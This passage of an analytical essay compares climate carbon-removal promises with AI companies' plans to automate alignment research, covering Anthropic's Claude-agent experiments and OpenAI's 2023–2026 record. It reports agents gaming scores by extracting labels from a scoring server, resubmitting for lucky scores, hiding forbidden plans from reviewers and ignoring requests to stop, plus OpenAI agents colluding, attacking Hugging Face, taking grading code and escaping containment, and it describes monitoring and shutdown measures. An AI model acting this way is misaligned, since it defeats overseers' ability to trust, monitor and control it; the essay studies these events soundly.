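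The table compares these amounts with the scenarios from Gidden and colleagues. The scenario figures are medians, so the columns do not always add up.

| Billions of tonnes a year | Forests and other established methods | Newer methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual removal, latest estimates | 2.2 | 0.002 | 2.2 |
| Immediate deep cuts, 2035 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| Immediate deep cuts, 2050 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 8.8 |
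| Immediate deep cuts, 2100 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| Deep cuts delayed by ten years, 2100 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 23.6 |

Countries' pledges add up to only 3.6 billion tonnes a year in 2050. That leaves a gap of 5.2 billion tonnes even if every country keeps its pledge and starts making deep cuts now.

The newer methods are growing quickly from a tiny base, by an average of 36% a year between 2020 and 2025. If that rate somehow continued for 25 years, they would remove about 4.4 billion tonnes in 2050, more than the scenarios require. But they would fall far short in the years before, removing about 9 million tonnes in 2030, when the scenarios require 70 million, and 44 million in 2035, when they require 360 million. Much of the intended removal would come years late, and the extra carbon dioxide would warm the planet in the meantime.

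The first edition of the removal report, in 2023, was too optimistic. It used companies' announcements to project that newer methods would remove more than 11 million tonnes a year by 2025, over five times what those methods achieved. A major reason for the shortfall was a stalled pipeline meant to carry carbon dioxide from 30 ethanol plants in the American Midwest to underground storage in North Dakota. Local opposition led the company to suspend construction until 2028. The obstacle was political as well as technical, as it was at Yucca Mountain.

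Demand is also fragile. Microsoft has bought 82% of the carbon credits from newer methods, and Edwards and colleagues call its recent adjustments to the pace of buying a sign of the industry's vulnerability. Few other customers will pay for something that benefits everyone equally.

It can also be hard to tell how much carbon dioxide a project has removed. An earlier edition credited direct air capture with 4,000 tonnes in 2023 by assuming that Orca, a plant in Iceland, had run at full capacity. Later records showed that the plant had captured substantially less. Net removal is harder to judge for ethanol plants with carbon capture. If analysts count only the emissions from capturing and burying the gas, it is 2–13% below the amount captured. One analysis that included growing the crops and clearing land found that a plant could emit 1.68 tonnes for every tonne it captured.

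Fire, drought or logging can return the carbon stored in forests to the air. The models behind the figure of 2.2 billion tonnes leave out natural disturbances, so Smith and colleagues think actual removal is probably lower.

### What a shortfall would add

Suppose a plan counts on removing 10 billion tonnes a year for 50 years, or 500 billion in total, and countries emit as much as the plan allows. If they remove only half of the promised amount, 250 billion tonnes stay in the air. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is that each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the world by 0.45°C:

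250 × 0.45 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.11°C

The panel's likely range, from 0.27 to 0.63°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, gives 0.07–0.16°C of warming beyond that already allowed for in the plan. If the plan delivered no removal, the best estimate would be about 0.23°C of extra warming. In either case, the extra warming would last for centuries unless somebody removed the carbon dioxide later.

The missing 250 billion tonnes equal a little under six years of current emissions. Countries could avoid the risk by emitting that much less, but they would have to decide before knowing whether removal will work. They would probably notice a shortfall as it developed, since they can compare each year's removal with the plan. But by then they would already have emitted much of the extra carbon dioxide.

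The calculation assumes that the promise of removal affects emissions only as much as the plan intended. Markusson and von Rothkirch (2026) cite estimates that such promises could weaken efforts to cut emissions and so raise temperatures to 0.3–1.5°C above the 1.5°C limit. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the low figure corresponds to about 670 billion tonnes and the high one to about 3,300 billion, which is about 75 years of emissions at today's rate. Promises of removal alone seem very unlikely to cause that much, so the upper figure is best treated as a worst case.

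### Whether the promise reduces action now

People who expect a later fix may do less to mitigate climate change today, even if they act in good faith. Researchers call this effect mitigation deterrence. McLaren and Markusson argue in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* that something like this has happened repeatedly since the first climate treaty. Each time governments changed how they expressed their goal, a new set of promised technologies made the goal seem affordable.

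| Summit | How governments framed the goal | Promised technologies | What had happened by about 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stable levels of greenhouse gases | Efficiency, forests, nuclear power | Britain's nuclear revival had produced one new plant |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, carbon capture at power stations | Efficiency and fuel switching fell short, and capture was negligible |
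| Copenhagen, 2009 | A maximum concentration in the air | Carbon capture, mostly at fossil-fuel plants | Negligible use |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–2012 | A carbon budget | Bioenergy with carbon capture | Negligible use |
| Paris, 2015 | A maximum temperature | Bioenergy with capture, then other removal methods | Newer methods remained unproven |

According to McLaren and Markusson, each technology entered the models as a way to make the target cheaper to meet. Emissions continued while people waited for it, until modellers could no longer meet the target without it. Some promises also encouraged new sources of emissions. Companies built fossil-fuel power stations described as ready for carbon capture, but hardly any capture equipment was installed. McLaren and Markusson expect that modellers may next have to include solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

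The pattern is suggestive, but it cannot show how much governments would have cut emissions without these promises. They might have set weaker targets. The history also focuses on technologies that disappointed. Solar panels and electric cars were once promises too, but they grew rapidly, and Edwards and colleagues use that growth as a benchmark for what carbon removal must achieve.

Experiments on the public have found that the prospect of a technological fix does little to deter efforts to cut emissions. The Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* describes an American study in which learning about removal had a very small effect or none, depending on the design, on how people saw the risks of climate change and whether they supported policies to cut emissions. In an experiment on Facebook with about 340,000 people, messages about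 removal or solar geoengineering mostly made no difference to support for an environmental charity. Players in a laboratory game invested more in cutting emissions when they also had the option of solar geoengineering.

Specialists are more worried. Hiar (2024), in *Carbon removal experts*, reports that researchers who study removal think it could discourage efforts to prevent emissions. Removal experts in a survey also expected it to expand rapidly but fall short of what the world needs to reach net zero. Markusson, in *Beyond doing both*, also warns that acknowledging the risk of discouraging prevention may make removal more respectable without leading anyone to reduce that risk.

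These findings are compatible, because the experiments test how ordinary people respond to reading about removal, while the specialists are concerned with governments and companies. A minister can approve a gas field because an official scenario has room for it, whatever voters think about carbon removal. The models make fewer cuts now if later removal is cheap enough. Reinhard (2026) is concerned with claims that removal will be widespread and cheap. In the earlier example, if the promised cost fell from $200 to $100 a tonne, the model would postpone any cut costing more than about $9. Nobody has measured how far real governments follow such results, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

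### How the AI plan differs

In both climate planning and the AI plan, people partly base how far they go ahead now on a fix they expect later. Progress in AI helps to produce that fix, since a more capable model may also be a better alignment researcher, whereas emissions do nothing to produce carbon removal. Planning as if the fix will never work, as Anderson and Peters advised for removal, could therefore mean giving up help that is already within reach. But the same progress makes the next system harder to align, so the plan works only if AI's ability to do alignment research grows at least as fast as the problem, and if developers use it for that purpose. A shortfall would also be harder to detect than one in carbon removal, which scientists can measure in tonnes.

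## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Climate planners count on newer carbon removal methods at a scale that nobody has tried. Automated alignment research is also young, but Anthropic has already tested it on real research problems. In two experiments in 2026, teams of Claude agents spent days devising, testing and improving methods for training other models, with little human help. In both experiments, people had first built a score the agents could use to judge each attempt.

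### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first experiment, which Anthropic published in April, dealt with weak-to-strong supervision, in which researchers use two models to imitate people training a system more capable than themselves. A weak model stands in for the people and labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. At worst, the stronger model ends up no better than the weak one, but at best it learns the intended task despite the wrong labels and does far better.

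Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used small Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion weights as teacher and student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

Performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (fully supervised student − weak teacher)

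Each term is a model's accuracy on test questions. The fully supervised student is the same strong model after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. If it reaches 65% after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered a quarter of the gap ((65 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.25).

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days. Each had its own workspace and could share results and code with the others. The correct labels stayed on a separate server, which scored the agents' predictions. After 800 agent-hours, the agents' best method reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

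The researchers had given each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that inspect a model's internal activity or changing how much each training example counts. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas. They reached almost three times the human score but still scored below 0.7. A fixed workflow also limited the agents because it kept them from trying a small experiment before committing to a large one. The agents therefore did best when people gave them different directions and then left them alone, although the study ran one team of nine for each condition.

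The human score was a modest target. Two people working eight-hour days for a week spent about 110 hours on the task, compared with the agents' 800. *Takes on Automating Alignment*, an online forum post, argues that people could have outscored the agents if they had run as many experiments. Nobody has tested this, and the human labour would cost far more than the agents.

Calculating this score requires correct labels, which people would not have for questions beyond their own ability. They would have to pick a method because it had worked on tasks like this one, then hope it also worked where they could not measure it. The value of the result therefore depends heavily on whether the methods transfer.

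### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to judging maths solutions and code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human result. The other recovered 0.75 on maths but left the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied on the strong model's own guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

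The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. It estimates when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong and relies more on the strong model's own preferences in those cases. Sonnet 4's preferences, as the researchers measured them, were too weak to correct many labels.

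The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* emphasises that the effect vanished in production. This describes the trial fairly, but one attempt with one method is weak evidence that nothing would transfer. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences too crudely. They also concede that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, which would also explain the poor results on code.

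### How the agents gamed the first score

The agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the student pick that answer. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also worked out which programs came from the same AI model and which of these groups contained more correct programs.

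Some agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing their answer to a single test question and checking the score. If the score rose, the new answer was right, and if it fell, the old one was. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. In another trick, an agent trained a model from many random starting points, kept the version with the best test score and used it to train the next generation.

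Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work. On maths and code, some shortcuts also worked on the harder test questions meant to expose them, because the same patterns appeared in both sets of questions. The researchers therefore let the agents develop methods only on the chat task, where shortcuts were harder to find.

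Even honest agents could check their work against the chat test as often as they liked, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method would do on new questions. But the method's score of 0.94 on maths suggests that most of the gain was real.

### Ten faults and a repeated loop

The second experiment, from August, closed some of these gaps. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, and they never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues chose ten faults that public benchmarks or similar tests could measure. For each one, they picked a small open model that had plenty of room to improve. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault at the same time, for up to 48 hours or until they stopped making progress. Four other Claude agents had surveyed the published research for them. Each agent then repeated these steps:

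1. Read the survey, the other agents' results and its own notes, then choose a method.
2. Write a short paper explaining the method before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, which rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy a more capable model's behaviour.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator, then post the score for the other agents to see.

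The evaluator scored each model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. A method that raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect, would close 0.75 of the gap (0.3 ÷ 0.4).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. Suppose a method closes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks. The ordinary average is 0.6, but the geometric mean is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3), or about 0.42, because the poor result on the third benchmark lowers it more. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, just as a single zero rules out a technology in the formula for Sarewitz and Nelson's rules. An agent therefore could not get a good score by excelling on the easy benchmarks and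 neglecting a hard one.

The table gives the best score that the agents reached for each fault, from the figures Anthropic published in August.

| Fault | Behaviour that the benchmarks measured | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
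| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in material the model is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request that the user has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what the model writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
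| Hallucination | Making claims that the source provided does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The overall score for sycophancy, 26%, is low partly because it is a geometric mean. The best method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, which implies that it closed only about 8% on the third.

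### Tests the agents never saw

A high score would mean little if the agents had only taught the models to pass those particular benchmarks. Chen and colleagues therefore kept another benchmark for each fault where the agents could not read it, testing the same kind of behaviour in a different setting. For example, the hidden benchmark for prompt injection had the model use software tools. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. Chosen methods also kept their gains when applied to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger.

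They also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays a user who tries to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The agents' methods lowered the grades for almost every fault and length of conversation. Selection was less likely to bias these results than those from the hidden benchmark, because the researchers had used the benchmark, but not the Petri grades, to choose which methods to examine further.

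But the method with the best benchmark score did not always get the best Petri grade. On deception, the untrained model had a grade of 7.5. A mid-ranked method lowered it to 5.4 and the top-ranked method to 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. On prompt injection, the mid-ranked method improved the grade from 8.7 to 2.5 and the top-ranked method improved it to 2.1. The agents spent much of their effort on improvements that barely changed the Petri grade. Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether the benchmarks had stopped measuring anything useful, the small models had reached their limits, or the gains continued too slowly to detect.

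The winning methods made models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults. The method for reducing reward hacking also lowered the model's maths score by 10 points. The evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, school maths or ability to follow instructions, but it could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 points, and none of these drops was large enough to trigger a rejection.

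This helps explain why the wording became more cautious. The first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its abstract described the methods as "preserving general capability". In the newest version, Chen and colleagues dropped "Reliably" from the title, limited it to "well-characterized" failures, and wrote "largely preserving" in the abstract. Anthropic's blog used the old title but the new "largely". The first version also contrasted "an objective benchmark" with a fallible human. The newest refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because people choose the benchmarks and AI models grade some of the answers. The main results stayed the same.

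### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper about one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to describe a training method and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The team turned each idea into code and scored it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150.

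However, the humans never saw a score, so they could not fix even a small mistake. The geometric mean made this worse, because a promising idea scored zero overall if it failed to improve one of the benchmarks. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero. The agents could revise their methods after every result, and their winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people then refine those methods.

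Anthropic's public summary gives a more striking impression by reporting that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%. The first figure averages the agents' best results from several runs, and the second averages six untested ideas. The same summary puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal. If that refers to the 82% in the table, the best human closed about 68% of the gap without running an experiment.

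Those two methods were also similar, because both trained the model to give the answer it would give without pressure. The agent's version added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model could learn to correct false statements without contradicting everything it read. This was a useful refinement of a published idea. Agents mostly made refinements of this kind, and on sycophancy 98% of their methods used one published technique.

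Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose for themselves, and found no difference. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, because the agents soon converged on the same approach. In the first experiment, however, different starting directions helped a great deal, so the benefit of human direction may depend on the task. The agents in both groups had read a survey of human research, so the result shows only that they did not need a person to choose their first idea.

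### Cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts

Claude models reviewed the records of all 1,601 attempts after the runs, including the agents' written reasoning. They found cheating in 39, or 2.4%, and the researchers excluded those attempts. Some involved more than one kind of cheating:

- In 26, the agent resubmitted essentially the same model in the hope of a luckier score.
- In 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark.
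- In 8, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

Resubmitting works because scores vary by chance. If repeated scores for the same model have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten will be about 4.6 points above the average (3 × 1.54). One agent called resubmitting "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result.

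The true rate could be higher, because the reviewers counted only the cheating they recognised. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the reviewers caught most of it, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning. A model that hid its intentions would be harder to catch, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Outsiders have seen similar behaviour. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by the research group Arcadia Impact, describes three projects by small teams of Claude agents. In one, the score rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought the project had gone well, but the logs showed that an agent had made more than ten nearly identical submissions to exploit random variation. A reader commented that they had told Claude its true goal was performance on a hidden test, yet its last 13 submissions still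 differed only in their random starting points. Agents elsewhere have taken more extreme measures to raise their scores.

### A weaker Claude works on a stronger one

In most of the August experiment, a powerful model improved much smaller ones. A handover would instead require Agent N to help align the more capable Agent N+1. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives its products. Sonnet 5 could create training examples but not change the training method.

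The automated researcher tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used roughly 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri result. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closes 72%. Anthropic describes the solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure, but that procedure has to do far more than fix these ten faults.

This is the closest that either experiment came to bootstrapping, and the result is encouraging, but it also had the weakest check. Sonnet 5 worked to improve the Petri result, and the researchers then used Petri to measure success, with no equivalent of the hidden benchmark. The two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. The same developer made both of them, the models that monitored the agents, and the models that ran the Petri audits in the main experiment.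 If Claude models share a blind spot, all of these checks could miss it, just as three plates with the same twist fit together perfectly.

### Improving a score and choosing one

The experiments show that AI agents can substantially raise scores on a measure that people have carefully designed and guarded, and that some of the improvement carries over to tests the agents have not seen. They do not show that agents can choose the right measure, and several of the results suggest that much depended on that choice.

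Chen and colleagues tested this by giving a team of agents only one benchmark for prompt injection. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap and made the model 12% worse. Three larger teams, each given a single jailbreak benchmark, also made good progress on it and almost none on the others. The agents were as capable as before and did what raised their score. The results differed because, in the main experiment, people had selected several benchmarks that no single trick would satisfy.

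People also had to anticipate how a model might look safe without being useful. In a further test, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour in a larger open model with 32 billion weights. The researchers had ruled out models that refused harmless requests more often than before. The best method that followed this rule scored 21.6 out of 100, and the best that broke it scored 48.0. Without the rule, the agents would have appeared more than twice as successful while making the model less helpful.

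Arcadia's most successful project gives some reason to think agents can help with this part too. The agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model that later training would not remove. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, then devised harder tests and found a method that worked. When Arcadia repeated the project, the new agents did much the same. In the least successful project, the agents had to collect evidence for an essay that an AI model would grade. They resubmitted almost the same text about 150 times and ignored requests to stop. Arcadia acknowledges that asking for a one-sided essay may have encouraged this.

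Wen and colleagues expect designing good evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, ahead of inventing and testing methods. *Alignment is not solved* is optimistic that people can keep up. It points out that researchers can already measure progress in several areas. In others, it suggests, they could write a grading guide, let agents optimise against it and revise it until it becomes hard to game. Each revision would help only if someone noticed how the agents had gamed the previous version, and the researchers who ran the first experiment had not foreseen the agents' tricks.

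Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment take far longer than 30 minutes. The researchers' results also do not cover research that people cannot reliably judge, where Bowkis and colleagues see the greatest danger. Rare or new faults have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues propose training a model on the histories of earlier systems to predict which faults the next one will have, but the model could learn only from faults that people had found.

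## OpenAI's plan from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's two experiments lasted days and used a scoring method that people had prepared in advance. OpenAI announced its plan for automated alignment research more than three years ago, with a deadline and a budget. Its record on those promises gives some idea of how such a plan fares in a company with products to sell and rivals to keep up with.

### The Superalignment team

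OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) acknowledged that the company's alignment methods relied on people to supervise AI, and that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI planned for Sutskever and Leike's team to build an automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align more capable systems step by step. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems, and Leike said on AXRP that the deadline was mid-2027.

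The announcement set a demanding standard for success, because the team would have to convince other machine learning and safety researchers with evidence and arguments. The team also planned to test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected the worst faults. Because the faults would be known in advance, this comes close to an independent check, but it covers only faults that researchers know how to create.

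OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. This amount was fixed, so its share of the company's total would shrink as OpenAI added computing power. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of its starting amount is a fortieth of its total three years later (0.2 ÷ 2³ = 0.025).

In December 2023 the team introduced weak-to-strong supervision, the problem on which Anthropic's agents later outscored two human researchers. But Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team within days. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever made no such complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI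 would build safe AI. OpenAI explained that it was spreading the team's work across its research groups to integrate safety more closely.

*Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised 20%. The announcement had set no schedule for providing the computing power, so outsiders could not see a shortfall developing.

OpenAI's explanation has some merit, since safety researchers who work apart from the people training the models may have little influence on that work. But the reorganisation left no team whose stated purpose was to meet the 2027 deadline.

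### From alignment researcher to AI researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set new deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person several days.

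| Promise | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2023 | mid-2027 | Not solved; OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |
| Give the effort 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 | July 2023 | over four years | Never delivered, according to *Fortune*'s sources |
| Build an automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
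| Build an automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | OpenAI reports strong progress |

The goal has changed along with the dates. In 2023 OpenAI wanted an automated alignment researcher. It now wants an automated AI researcher that will advance both deep learning and alignment. OpenAI points out that such a system could also do safety research, but the same system could work only on making models more capable. It is also due about nine months after the Superalignment team had planned to finish its work.

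OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met the intern goal, and its later figures make that judgment debatable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, they completed 35%, up from 13%.

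This fits OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction, and a human intern would need help too. But a project requires completing many small tasks. If successes were independent, an agent would complete five two-to-four-hour tasks in a row without help only about 2% of the time (0.46⁵ ≈ 0.02). OpenAI found that in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks where agents succeeded, a person had stepped in at least once.

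The rates also vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Neither figure is much evidence of how well agents would do alignment research. In September OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is a sensible way to measure coding, but much alignment research has uncertain outcomes, so the method would tend to leave out the work the plan most depends on.

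OpenAI's researchers are handing more work to AI agents. Until June 2026, the agents ran for fewer hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. eWeek cautions that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in August, and $2,400 by October, according to the November sequel to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That is two doublings in about two months, which matches the monthly doubling reported in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the top researchers' use at $23,000 a day.

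More agent labour does not necessarily produce more results. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But the pseudonymous online commenter Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, noticed that this rate had nearly levelled off in OpenAI's November charts while agent use rose sharply. Grendel1209 took this as a reason to doubt METR's finding that AI has greatly accelerated Anthropic's research. It could also mean that OpenAI's researchers are running out of processors for their experiments, since OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks. In that case, alignment researchers with plenty of agents could still be as short of computing power as Leike's team was.

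### What the agents did in July and September

In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating how well its agents could attack computer systems, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another, but METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the evaluation, and less to steal the answers.

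According to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes, on July 19 five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI had discovered the intrusion by the next day, when it shut down the service that ran code for training.

The agents' apparent interest in the scoring resembles the cheating in Anthropic's experiments, where some agents extracted correct labels from a scoring server, and it could arise without a hidden long-term goal. The agents' communication is a separate problem for the handover, in which many copies of Agent N would examine Agent N+1 and one another. A developer that counts those copies as independent checks must be sure they cannot coordinate, and OpenAI's attempt to isolate its agents failed.

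OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its agents, but it did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had concentrated on agents used by its staff and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest.

In a second escape, on September 20, an internal research model gained limited access to the internet from an environment OpenAI had restricted. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed. Less than five weeks earlier, OpenAI had described new barriers between its riskier research and the internet, so either the barriers had a gap or they did not yet cover everything.

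### The pauses and the new conditions

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

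OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step as it produces text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

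Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The percentage happens to match the Superalignment promise, but a company can quietly fail to hand over a research budget, whereas if every run must be monitored, spending on safety grows automatically as the company runs its models more. Monitoring can only catch misbehaviour, though, and somebody still has to find out how to train models that do not misbehave.

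Other OpenAI models took up most of the computing power freed by the pause. On August 7 the company found preliminary evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, might be dangerously good at attacking computer systems, so it restricted where Astra could run. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so total use fell by only about 2%.

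The restriction may have been meant to move work to less dangerous models. Most of the Astra runs between July 20 and August 6 were also meant to test the new safeguards. But whether a pause on one model gives alignment researchers time to catch up depends partly on how the company uses the computing power instead.

The commercial pressure also continued. Astra was on sale by September 11, less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the pause. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use by customers led OpenAI to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

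OpenAI paused again after the September escape, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. During that pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about the risks like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that making such arguments as rigorous for AI will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

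The conditions now in force date from November 18, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI reviews a model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before releasing it to the public. Its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain the others. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place offline, and the system stops a job automatically if monitoring detects a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

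A thirty-five-second shutdown is much better than a kill switch that fails, but someone or something still has to notice the problem and order the shutdown. OpenAI also wrote these conditions itself and decides whether it has met them, whereas Sweden's government could keep a finished nuclear reactor idle until it was satisfied with the plan for the waste. The two pauses show that OpenAI will stop some of its most valuable work for a while. But both came after an agent had escaped, so they are weaker evidence that the company would stop only because an assessment was uncertain.

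### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

On the day OpenAI declared that it had its research intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay about the dangers of going faster. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported both. Pachocki strongly expects that AI progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He doubts that anyone is ready for the consequences.

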